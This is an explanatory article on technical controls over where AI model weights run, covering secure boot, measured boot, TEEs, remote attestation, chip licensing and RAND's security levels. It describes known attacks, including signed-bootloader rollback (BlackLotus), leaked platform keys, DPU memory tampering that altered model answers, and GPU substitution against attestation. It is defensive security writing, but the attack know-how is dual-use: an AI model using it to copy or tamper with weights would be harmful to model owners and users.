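# Secure boot and encrypted inference as controls over where AI models run

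## What it means to control where a model runs

After training, an AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. A company that has trained a model may keep the weights on its own servers and let customers reach them over the internet, or it may place them on machines that somebody else runs, such as in a cloud company's data centre, a hospital's server room or another country. Controlling where the model runs means using technical measures, in addition to any contract, to ensure that the weights work only on machines the company has approved. Secure boot makes a machine start only approved software. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what software the machine has started, and encrypted model serving keeps the weights unreadable until that check succeeds.

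Controlling where a model runs is difficult because its weights are easy to copy. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) calls them "merely files", and a readable copy works as well as the original on any machine with enough suitable chips. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research institution RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, they then need only computing power for inference, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024, and the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which a thief might infer from the weights. They can also remove most of the model's safeguards, as Google DeepMind (2025) points out, and their use no longer passes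 through the developer's monitoring. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, based on press reports about Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Owners of other valuable secrets can often keep them offline. OpenAI's examples are cryptocurrency "cold wallets" and the master keys behind the web's security certificates. But model weights are useful mainly for answering requests, so working copies have to be on connected machines.

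### Chip, software and place

"Where" a model runs can mean three things. It can mean a particular chip or group of chips. In its 2024 post, OpenAI envisions weights that only GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) belonging to authorised parties could decrypt. "Where" can also mean a software environment with an approved operating system, an approved inference program and no extra tool that writes the weights to a disk. Finally, it can mean a place on Earth. In its security approach for the OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI writes that the risks of some advanced models may be incompatible with certain deployment environments, and it reviews deployments beforehand.

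Control in one of these senses does not guarantee control in the others. An approved chip can still run approved software after it is moved to another country, and a data centre in an approved country can run a tampered inference program. Hardware can record which chip it is and what software it has loaded, but an ordinary AI chip contains nothing that measures its location, so a restriction by country needs other evidence.

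An owner may want to prevent the model from running elsewhere, to prove to a customer or regulator that a run took place on a certain machine with a certain program, or both. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) pointed out that outsiders had no way to confirm that a developer who trained a model meeting safety requirements had then deployed that same model. Prevention and proof rely on much the same mechanisms, but prevention fails permanently once a single readable copy escapes, while a proof remains valid for the run it covers. Because it covers only that run, the proof cannot rule out that other copies are running elsewhere.

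### Owner, operator and user

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, distinguishes three parties. The model owner built or adapted the model. The operator (the paper's "service provider") runs the machine and may be able to open its case. The user supplies the inputs and receives the outputs.

The owner's main worry about the operator is that it will copy the model, since an administrator who can read a server's memory can read the weights in it. The owner may also distrust users, some of whom may try to reconstruct the model from its answers. A user may want to keep prompts and answers from both the operator and the owner, and may want to confirm that the program receiving, for example, a medical record is the advertised model and not something that stores the record. The operator wants to host the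 service while assuring the owner and users that it cannot see their secrets. To do this, it gives up some control, because it cannot inspect the memory of the program it hosts.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A bank that runs a leased model on its own servers is both operator and user. This is the hardest case for the owner, because the party with legitimate access to the model's answers also physically possesses the machine. A developer that serves its model from its own data centre is both owner and operator, so the remaining danger to the weights comes from intruders and employees. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to keep the weights unreadable even to itself, from the start of training.

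Ordinary encryption does not protect a model's weights during inference, because inference multiplies the user's inputs by the weights and needs both unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on data without decrypting it, would avoid this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights are therefore readable on a chip while the model runs, and protecting them depends on who can access that chip's memory during that time.

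### The cryptographic parts

Cryptography here provides what the Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls confidentiality (stopping unauthorised viewing) and integrity (preventing or detecting unauthorised changes).

A hash function helps check integrity by turning a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With the standard function SHA-256, the word "hello" gives 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives 64 characters that begin 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so people can check whether two files are identical by comparing their hashes. Hardware can record the hash of the operating system it has just loaded, and engineers call this record a measurement. Anyone who knows the approved system's hash can compare it with the measurement to tell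 whether the hardware loaded that system.

A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer publishes a public key that anyone can use to check the signature, and keeps secret the matching private key, which is the only key that can produce it. If a chip maker signs its firmware, the low-level software inside a device, and an attacker then alters one byte, the check fails. A successful check shows that the maker approved the file, but the file may still contain mistakes.

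Symmetric encryption keeps data confidential and uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt it. It is fast enough for terabyte-sized files, and the key need only be 32 bytes long. A model's owner can therefore leave the encrypted weights on the operator's disks and focus on protecting the key.

The owner still has to send those 32 bytes to a distant machine, and can use public-key encryption to do it. The machine generates a pair of keys and sends the owner the public one. The owner encrypts the 32 bytes with it, and only the private key, which never leaves the machine, can decrypt them. But the owner cannot tell from the public key alone whether it came from the approved machine or an impostor's laptop.

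All of this protects data in storage and on the network. To protect data while a processor works on it, engineers use a trusted execution environment, or TEE, a part of a machine whose memory and code the machine's own operator is meant to be unable to read or change. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2022) defines a TEE by its assurance of data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity, and the industry calls computing inside one "confidential computing". The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes the cycle. The program works on unencrypted data inside the TEE, isolated from other untrusted code, and the modified data is encrypted again when it leaves for main memory. An administrator with full control of the operating system who dumps the TEE's memory should therefore get only scrambled bytes. Debugging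 tools that could trace the program do not work inside the TEE either. Some products, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one). According to ANSSI, the processor needs unencrypted code to start from, so the initial program is not secret, and any secrets have to arrive once the TEE is running.

When the machine powers on, code and keys fixed in its chip at manufacture (the root of trust) check the signature on the first piece of software. Each piece of software then checks the next, up to the inference program, while the hardware records a hash at each stage. The hardware signs these hashes and sends them to a verifier, a service that compares them with the values the owner expects. If they match, a key-release service sends the decryption key in a form that only that TEE can open. The TEE decrypts the weights inside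 protected memory and starts answering requests. A machine that fails any of the checks doesn't receive the key and can't decrypt the weights.

### The first prototype and OpenAI's call for new hardware

In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the start-up Mithril Security built a small working version of this chain. In their scenario, a "custodian" has a valuable model and a "borrower" wants to run it on its own infrastructure, but the custodian does not trust the borrower with the weights. They imagined a country such as the United States leasing advanced models to its allies on these terms.

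Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* sets out the steps. The borrower's server starts a TEE (here an "enclave" on an Intel processor with the SGX feature) that contains no model. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and presents signed evidence of its code and its memory isolation. The custodian's server checks the evidence, establishes an encryption key with the enclave and sends the model (COVIDNet in the demonstration). Before every inference, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has queries left in their quota. If the custodian turns that server off, the enclave rejects all further requests. The borrower cannot get around this by deleting the quota check, because the altered program would have a different hash and the custodian's server would not send it the model. An accidental failure at the custodian's end would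 also stop the model.

The prototype ran on ordinary processors, which were too slow for large models, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that certain hardware attacks still needed countermeasures. Running large models fast enough required the same protections on AI chips. On 3 May 2024, OpenAI listed "trusted computing for AI accelerators" first among six security measures it wanted the industry to develop. It asked for GPUs whose authenticity and integrity outsiders could verify cryptographically, for weights that stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, and for GPUs with unique identities, so that an owner could encrypt weights for a chosen group of them. OpenAI cautioned that confidential computing for GPUs was only just reaching the market, that the equivalent on ordinary processors had a history of vulnerabilities, and that success was "far from given".

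According to the essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, production systems at Apple, Google and Meta all run inference in trusted execution environments (TEEs), chiefly so that the company hosting the model cannot read what users type. By the essay's account, users must still trust the chip maker, among others.

### Determined misuse

Whether a control is strong enough depends on who is trying to defeat it. The most widely used scale comes from RAND's 2024 report, which defines five security levels for model weights, each matched to a class of attacker. The following table condenses the definitions as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

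| Security level | Attackers the system should thwart | Rough size of the operation | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have fewer resources but real access | $1 million |
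| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, but for SL5 RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights, and RAND made it part of SL4. Developers have adopted the scale for their own targets. Google DeepMind's framework of April 2026 sets a "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. The analysis *Google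 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this level is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could construct SL5 inference facilities with proven technology if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. That conclusion applies to purpose-built sites for uses such as national security, not to a rack of standard chips in a customer's basement. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that makers of commercial AI chips still exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist.

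"Determined misuse" here covers four kinds of adversary. A thief, whether an outside hacker or a disgruntled employee, falls mostly within SL1 to SL3 on RAND's scale, and a state belongs at SL4 or SL5. A dishonest operator is harder to place, because the scale grades attackers largely by money, people and time, and a small firm with little of any of these may still have the machine in its own building. An adversary can also be both a state and an operator. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state that steals in secret, and it warns that developers will have a significantly harder time in countries whose intelligence services use the power of the state on their own soil. An owner therefore has a security reason, apart from any export rule, to care which country a machine is in.

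Controls on where a model runs do not stop a permitted user with harmful aims, who has no need to steal anything. A customer who requests help with a cyberattack from an approved model on an approved chip in an approved country passes every check. RAND left the misuse of legitimate access out of its 2024 report. It also left out models whose weights are already public, where it saw no value in securing particular copies. Google DeepMind's company policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), makes the same distinction between security and misuse. Its security mitigations keep the weights from being stolen or altered, while separate deployment mitigations, such as safety training and monitoring, deal with what people ask the model to do.

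## Secure boot: making a machine start only approved software

A computer starts up in stages, each of which loads the next. An early stage can change anything that comes after it. A tampered bootloader (the small program that loads the operating system) can alter the operating system as it loads, and security software that starts later may never detect the change. Secure boot therefore has each stage check the next one's signature, beginning with the code fixed in the chip.

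### How a server starts

The first code to run in a modern server is built into the processor. It checks the motherboard's firmware, usually called UEFI, which sets up the memory and finds a disk to start from. The server's maker signs this firmware and burns a hash of the maker's public key into the processor's fuses, tiny links that can change only once. If the signature does not match, the processor stops the machine, unless the maker has chosen a less strict setting.

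*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), a white paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes how secure boot checks a server's bootloader. The motherboard stores a set of certificates, which are public keys labelled with their owners' names. Server makers often preload certificates from Microsoft and from the Linux companies Canonical and Red Hat. The UEFI firmware checks the bootloader against these certificates. The machine halts if the bootloader is unsigned, if its signature matches no stored certificate, or if the matching certificate is on a list of revoked ones.

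The bootloader checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and does not start it if the check fails. On many Linux servers, Microsoft has signed only a small first bootloader called shim. Shim contains the Linux distributor's public key, and the main bootloader and kernel need signatures that match that key. The kernel then checks its drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as GPUs. A driver with a bad signature may stop the start-up, or the system may start without that driver.

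UEFI keeps one list of approved signers and files and another of forbidden ones. Any change to either list must be signed with an update key. The holder of the platform key, normally the server maker, decides which update keys are valid. After the physical machine has started, a confidential virtual machine on it repeats most of these checks for its own kernel and drivers.

### How a data-centre GPU starts

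A GPU contains several small processors that run their own firmware. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs have a root of trust on the chip and run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. After the firmware loads, the hardware blocks changes to it until the next reset.

NVIDIA has published little about the order of these steps. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the order for the H100, a Hopper GPU. They watched what NVIDIA's open-source driver sent to the chip and compared this with patents and a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer. The description below follows their account.

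1. The Foundation Security Processor starts first. Permanent code inside it checks its firmware, and on boards with a separate security chip, that chip checks the firmware as well.
2. The NVIDIA driver, which runs on the server's main processor, puts the firmware for the GPU System Processor into ordinary, unprotected memory. This second processor manages the GPU. The driver tells the Foundation Security Processor where the firmware is and supplies the hashes, public keys and signatures.
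3. The Foundation Security Processor copies the first part of that firmware and verifies its signature. Only then can this part run.
4. The first part copies the larger remainder into the GPU's own memory, verifies it and starts it.
5. The GPU System Processor starts a third processor, SEC2, which decrypts incoming data and, the patents suggest, signs the GPU's attestation reports. This step rests on the forum post, because it takes place inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

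The driver only delivers the firmware, so if an operator tampers with the files on the server, the GPU will not start them. But secure boot does not stop the operator from turning off confidential computing mode, which enables the GPU's isolation and encrypted transfers. The GPU runs properly signed firmware whether the mode is on or off. The setting can be stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset.

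### Refusing and recording

Secure boot refuses software that fails a check. Measured boot lets the software run but records its hash, so that somebody can later find out what started. Many servers keep the record in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with special registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only hand over a new measurement, and the TPM then computes

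new value = H(old value || measurement)

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and || means joining two strings end to end. The register starts from a fixed value, often all zeros, each time the machine restarts.

In a toy version, the register and the measurements are two-digit numbers, and H joins the register's value and a measurement into a four-digit number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The firmware's measurement is 12, the bootloader's is 45 and the kernel's is 78. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 12 gives 0012, which leaves 12. Joining 12 and 45 gives 1245, which leaves 81. Joining 81 and 78 gives 8178, which leaves 30, so the register holds 30 at the end of the approved start-up.

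| Start-up | Measurements in order | Register after each stage |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12, 45, 78 | 12, 81, **30** |
| Altered bootloader | 12, 46, 78 | 12, 82, **33** |
| Bootloader and kernel swapped | 12, 78, 45 | 12, 17, **96** |

Changing the bootloader's measurement by one, or putting the same three measurements in a different order, changes the final value. With the toy function, an attacker who altered the bootloader could easily bring the final value back to 30 by looking for a kernel whose measurement is 75, but SHA-256 prevents this in practice.

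Each stage measures the next one before starting it, so a malicious bootloader's hash is already in the register when the bootloader runs. The bootloader can add measurements but cannot remove its own. This works only if the code that makes the first measurement does so correctly, so measured boot also depends on the fixed code in the chip. The H100 keeps a comparable record, with room for 64 measurements of firmware and settings, and can sign the record and send it to a verifier.

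Measured boot by itself doesn't prevent any software from running. If a machine starts malware, measured boot only records the malware's hash. But a hash identifies software more precisely than a signature does, because an approved party may have signed a hundred versions of the same bootloader, and each version has its own hash. A verifier can therefore reject an old version that secure boot accepts.

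### Old software with a valid signature

A signature remains mathematically valid after someone finds a flaw in the signed file. An attacker who cannot forge a signature can therefore install an older, flawed version that has a genuine one, and use the flaw to run unsigned code. Files as large as UEFI firmware usually have flaws. *Broken Trust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) counted about 7.1 million lines of C code in one laptop's UEFI firmware, compared with 6.5 million in a standard build of the Linux kernel.

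In March 2023 the security company ESET confirmed that the malware BlackLotus could get past secure boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Sellers had offered it on hacking forums for $5,000 since at least October 2022. Microsoft had repaired the flaw it used in January 2022, but the old bootloaders were still not on the list of forbidden files. BlackLotus brought its own copies of them, and the firmware accepted them because Microsoft had signed them. An attacker first needed administrator rights on the machine. Once installed, the malware ran before the operating system and could turn off the system's defences.

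Revoking the old files, which means putting them on the forbidden list, would have closed the gap, but a revoked bootloader also stops working for its legitimate users. When Microsoft released revocations against BlackLotus in May 2023, it left them off by default because a machine that applied them could no longer start from older recovery disks and backups. The list can also run out of room. In 2020, researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in the bootloader of most Linux systems. The response added three certificates and 150 file hashes to the list, taking up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical motherboard reserves for it. Linux developers have since given each boot component a generation number, so that one short entry can block every earlier generation.

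Rollback protection applies the same idea inside a chip. The chip stores the lowest firmware version it will accept, often in fuses, and refuses anything older even if the signature is valid. Because nobody can restore a blown fuse, the operator cannot go back to an older version if the new one is faulty. NVIDIA lists software rollback among the attacks its confidential computing mode should resist.

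Revocation also depends on keys that have to be replaced. Most PCs and many servers rely on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which expired between June and October 2026. The machines kept working, because UEFI firmware generally ignores the expiry date when it checks a bootloader. But a machine that never received the 2023 replacements cannot accept bootloaders or additions to the forbidden list that are signed only with the new keys. It therefore keeps starting software it already trusts, even if flaws are later found in it.

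### Leaked keys and flawed first code

The checks work only if nobody but the rightful owner can use a signing key. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly disclosed that this was not true of more than 200 computer models, a flaw it named PKfail. Their makers, including Dell, Intel and Supermicro, had shipped them with a platform key that a firmware supplier had created for testing. The key's label included the words "DO NOT TRUST". Its private half had leaked in a public code repository, protected by a four-character password. Anyone with the private half and administrator access to an affected machine could approve new update keys, and through them any bootloader. Secure boot would still appear to be on and working. Owners could fix the flaw by installing firmware with a new platform key.

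A software update cannot repair a flaw in the fixed code of the first stage. NVIDIA's Tegra X1, a chip for mobile devices, had a flaw in the part of its permanent boot code that handles USB recovery. Two groups of researchers published it in April 2018. It let someone holding the device run their own code before the chip had checked any signature. The best-known product with the chip was Nintendo's Switch games console, of which Nintendo had sold about 15 million. Only newly manufactured consoles had the fix. An AI data centre in the same position would have to replace its chips or guard them physically.

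### Changing a model after a clean start

Secure boot checks software only as it loads, and a server contains other computers that can access its memory afterward. One is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets technicians restart, repair and update a server remotely, even when the server is off. Another is the data processing unit (DPU), which handles networking and storage. NVIDIA builds a DPU into every computing and storage system of its Vera Rubin platform and promotes it as a layer of security that keeps working even after an attacker has taken over the server.

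*Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), from the security company Eclypsium, describes an October 2026 demonstration with NVIDIA of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA computing platform. One altered model gave a vastly higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. An attacker with access to the DPU can read and change the machine's memory, and the attack takes less than a minute. The attacker could presumably also copy unencrypted weights from that memory.

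To carry out the attack, an attacker generally has to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. NVIDIA told CNN that strong memory access protections can block the attack and that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the attacks are the same kind as earlier ones that use direct memory access, which lets a device read and write memory without going through the main processor. He saw no reason to doubt the results.

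The usual defence is the IOMMU, hardware that confines each device to the memory assigned to it. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes a different attack that also needs the IOMMU to be off, and notes that this is the default in BIOS settings. A confidential virtual machine goes further by blocking devices from directly accessing its private memory unless its owner's software approves them.

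The network conditions are plausible. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC firmware used in data centres and wrote nine working exploits. In January 2026, Binarly described two flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that let attackers install malicious firmware, which can remain after the operator wipes the server and sets it up for the next customer. According to Cyber Security News, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit in June 2025, reportedly the first BMC flaw listed there.

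### A licence as a condition for starting

Secure boot makes a chip's operation depend on its software being signed. A chip could also require a signed licence to run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss this as "offline licensing" in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which draws on a workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers. One example is chips exported to a country where theft or smuggling is likely, because a stolen chip would stop being useful when its licence expired.

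In their design, a licence is a short signed message that allows a chip to do a certain amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and when the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains another licence. The meter could count calculations, data moved to memory or energy. In one earlier proposal, the preferred measure is clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor, because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, for example, a licence for 3.9 quadrillion cycles would last about 30 days if the chip ran continuously.

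The licence has to work even if the chip's owner tries to cheat. The chip stores the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, and uses it to detect forged licences. Each licence names one chip by its device number, so the owner can't use it on other chips. Licences also carry rising serial numbers, and the chip rejects any licence whose number is not higher than the last one it accepted, which prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The owner may still attack the meter or the circuit that slows the chip, or cut the power at a chosen moment. O'Gara and colleagues regard research on such licences for AI chips as only beginning, and they leave open how far existing secure boot technology could protect the licences. Short-lived licences would limit the value of a stolen chip but would require frequent renewals, possibly for hundreds of thousands of chips at one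 site.

Intel already sells something similar, called Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock certain processor functions. This shows that a chip can check a licence in ordinary commercial use. It is weaker evidence that a licence would hold against a smuggler or a state, since a business that cheated Intel would risk a lawsuit to save a modest fee, and attackers put more effort into breaking a lock on a valuable chip. In November 2026 TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* reported that a researcher with physical access to an NVIDIA card from 2021 had restored computing units and memory that NVIDIA had disabled at the factory, increasing the card's usable memory from 8 gigabytes to 80. The researcher changed fuses that were meant to be locked. Chip designers also rely on such fuses for device numbers, keys and version limits. The card's chip is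 two generations older than Blackwell, so the result does not show that current chips have the same weakness.

Bill Foster, a Democratic US representative and former physicist, wants to make licensing compulsory. In May 2025 Reuters reported that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking exported chips and preventing those without a proper export licence from booting. TrendForce, a market research firm, noted that preventing a chip from booting would be technically harder than tracking it. The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would help locate chips but could not disable them. In November 2026 Foster announced a stricter proposal for the following year. According to Infobae, it would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

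This kind of licence controls computing power and is not tied to any particular model, so a licensed chip would run a stolen model as readily as a purchased one.

### Why secure boot does not hold a model in place

Secure boot controls which software a machine starts, but it does not tie a model's weights to that machine. The weights are a file that the software reads later, so an unencrypted copy can also run on a machine with secure boot turned off.

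The operator can also weaken the check on the original server. Anyone who controls an ordinary server's firmware settings can usually turn secure boot off, or add their own certificate so that the machine accepts whatever they sign. Secure boot therefore protects an honest operator against intruders better than it protects a model's owner against a dishonest operator. GPU firmware is different because only NVIDIA can sign it, but the signature does not cover which model the GPU runs.

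To restrict the weights to machines that have started only approved software, the owner also needs the encrypted delivery and conditional key release described earlier. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* (2026) includes both in its reference design.

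## Remote attestation: proving to others what is running

Measured boot records what software a machine has started, but the operator controls the machine and could show a model's owner a false record. In remote attestation, a chip in the machine signs the record with a private key that the operator cannot read, so the owner can detect a false record.

### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a model's owner wants to send its decryption key to a rented server with eight NVIDIA GPUs and one Intel processor, which runs a confidential virtual machine. The Intel steps below follow *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), and the GPU steps follow *EnclaveX* (2026) and Gu and colleagues.

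1. The processor measures the virtual machine as it starts. Software inside the virtual machine generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before.
3. The virtual machine gives the processor the nonce and the new public key. The processor puts them in a report with the measurements, and adds a code that only this processor can compute.
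4. The quoting enclave, a separate protected program from Intel, checks the code and signs the report with a key that Intel has certified. Intel calls the signed report a quote.
5. The virtual machine passes the nonce to each GPU. Each GPU returns its own report, signed with a key that derives from a secret in the chip's fuses.
6. The verifier receives all nine reports and checks them.

| What the verifier checks | What the check prevents |
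|---|---|
| The signature leads through a chain of certificates to Intel or NVIDIA | Fake hardware, such as a program that imitates a protected chip |
| The maker has not revoked any certificate in the chain | Use of a chip whose keys have leaked |
| The report contains the nonce from this exchange | Replay of an old report |
| The measurements and settings match the expected values | Altered software, or a virtual machine with debugging left on |
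| The processor's signature covers the new public key | Redirection of the secret to somebody else |
| The CPU and GPU reports belong to the same machine | Substitution of an unprotected GPU |

Intel and NVIDIA don't have to sign every report themselves because they certify their chips' keys in advance. On the H100, a chain of five certificates connects NVIDIA's root key to the key that signs the report.

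The signed report includes the machine's new public key, which prevents an impostor's laptop from posing as the machine. If the operator replaced the machine's key with the operator's own on the way to the owner, the replacement would not match the key in the report.

Real systems have shipped or nearly shipped without some of these checks. The security company Trail of Bits audited a WhatsApp feature that processes private messages with AI inside TEEs. According to its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the attestation reports at first contained no nonce, so an attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. The system also accepted the patch level that the firmware reported instead of reading it from AMD's signed certificate. Meta, WhatsApp's owner, fixed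 both problems before the launch.

### The acceptance rule

The verifier accepts the server only if every check succeeds. With ∧ for "and", the rule for a single chip *i* is

OK(*i*) = Genuine(*i*) ∧ Unrevoked(*i*) ∧ Fresh(*i*) ∧ Expected(*i*)

and the rule for the whole server is

Accept = OK(CPU) ∧ OK(GPU 0) ∧ … ∧ OK(GPU 7) ∧ Bound ∧ KeySigned

Bound means the nine reports come from one machine. KeySigned means the processor's signature covers the public key the owner will use to encrypt the secret. Accept is false if any term is false.

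Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for Blackwell GPUs in which every check passes. For GPU 0, the signature and certificates are valid, the nonce matches, debugging is off and secure boot is on. Driver version 590.48.01 and version 97.00.D9.00.35 of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware, match their reference values. If the other GPUs and the processor also pass, and the last two terms are true, the owner can send the key.

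Now suppose GPU 5 has an older VBIOS version, which the owner has excluded because of a known flaw. Its signature, certificates, nonce and settings all pass their checks, but Expected(GPU 5) is false. Accept is therefore false, and the server doesn't get the key even though the other seven GPUs passed.

NVIDIA publishes a signed list of reference values, called a reference integrity manifest, for each version of the driver and VBIOS. According to *EnclaveX*, the verifier reads the version from the GPU's report and fetches the manifest for that version. An old but genuine VBIOS therefore matches its own manifest. To exclude it, either the owner must set a minimum version in their policy or NVIDIA must revoke the old manifest's certificate.

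A draft standard from engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA also shows how much depends on policy. The sample result in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) marks the processor's patch level "OutOfDate" and cites two Intel security advisories, but its overall status is "affirming", the label for a trustworthy machine. The sample merely illustrates the format, but an owner who read only the overall status would send the key to a machine with known flaws.

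### Why the CPU and GPU reports must belong together

A verifier needs evidence from the processor as well as the GPU's report, because the weights pass through the virtual machine's memory on their way to the GPU, and software in the virtual machine controls the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode therefore requires a processor that supports confidential virtual machines, and *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential programs on clusters of servers, bases trust in the GPU on that processor. Composite attestation combines evidence from the processor and the GPU into one result.

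Two valid reports, one from the processor and one from a GPU, are still not enough unless something ties them together. Suppose an operator has one GPU in confidential computing mode and another with the mode off. The operator attaches the unprotected GPU to the virtual machine and forwards the nonce to the protected one, which signs a genuine report. The verifier receives valid reports for the processor and a GPU, but the weights go to the unprotected GPU, whose memory the operator can read.

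A shared secret ties the GPU to the virtual machine. When the GPU starts in confidential computing mode, it and the driver inside the virtual machine agree on this secret and derive from it the keys that encrypt all later traffic between them. Chantasantitam and colleagues include the setup of this session in the processor's quote, together with the GPU's report. An operator who forwarded a report from a different GPU would not have the session keys for that GPU.

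In the draft by Kostal and colleagues, the attestation result records whether all components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". Under the draft's rule, the owner releases secrets only if every component is both trusted and bound. The result covers only the components present at the time of attestation, so the system has to block later changes, such as attaching another GPU, or repeat the attestation. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with each other, which may not hold for a large model spread over several GPUs.

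### Who runs the verifier

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service usually verifies the GPU's evidence. Intel Trust Authority, a similar service, checks the processor's quote itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. It then returns one signed token with both results. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no token, which can prevent a correctly configured server from getting its key. Intel also offers a local GPU verifier, but it still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation lists.

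A model's owner can also run its own verifier. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes a comparable choice for customers of the Canadian AI company's encrypted hosting service. These customers check the machine before sending it prompts, but the exchange is the same as when an owner checks it before sending weights. On servers with AMD processors, a program on the customer's computer sends the nonce and checks the processor's evidence directly, which engineers call the background check model. On servers with Intel processors, the server first obtains a token from Intel Trust Authority, valid for only a few minutes, and then presents it to the customer's program, as a traveller presents a passport.

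An owner who runs the verifier no longer has to trust an outside service to do it, but still has to trust the chip makers, because they certify the keys that sign the reports. NVIDIA's role is especially large because it makes the GPU, certifies its keys and publishes the values that count as correct. The usual argument for accepting this, from *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), is that a cloud company would need the chip maker's help to cheat, and the two are unlikely to conspire against a customer. That argument is reasonable for a business renting servers, but less reassuring to a government that distrusts the chip maker's home country.

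### What a pass does not show

A measurement identifies software but does not show that the software is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of a TEE with a remote-login program left on. It could produce a correct report, and an administrator could then log in and change the code. An inference program with a bug that writes weights to an unprotected disk would also pass if its hash was on the approved list.

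A successful attestation also doesn't cover data that the machine never measured. In the WhatsApp system, the server loaded some configuration settings after taking the measurement. Trail of Bits found that a malicious insider could have used these settings to load hostile code into the TEE, and the attestation would still have passed. The audit found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four before launch, and chose not to fix eight minor ones.

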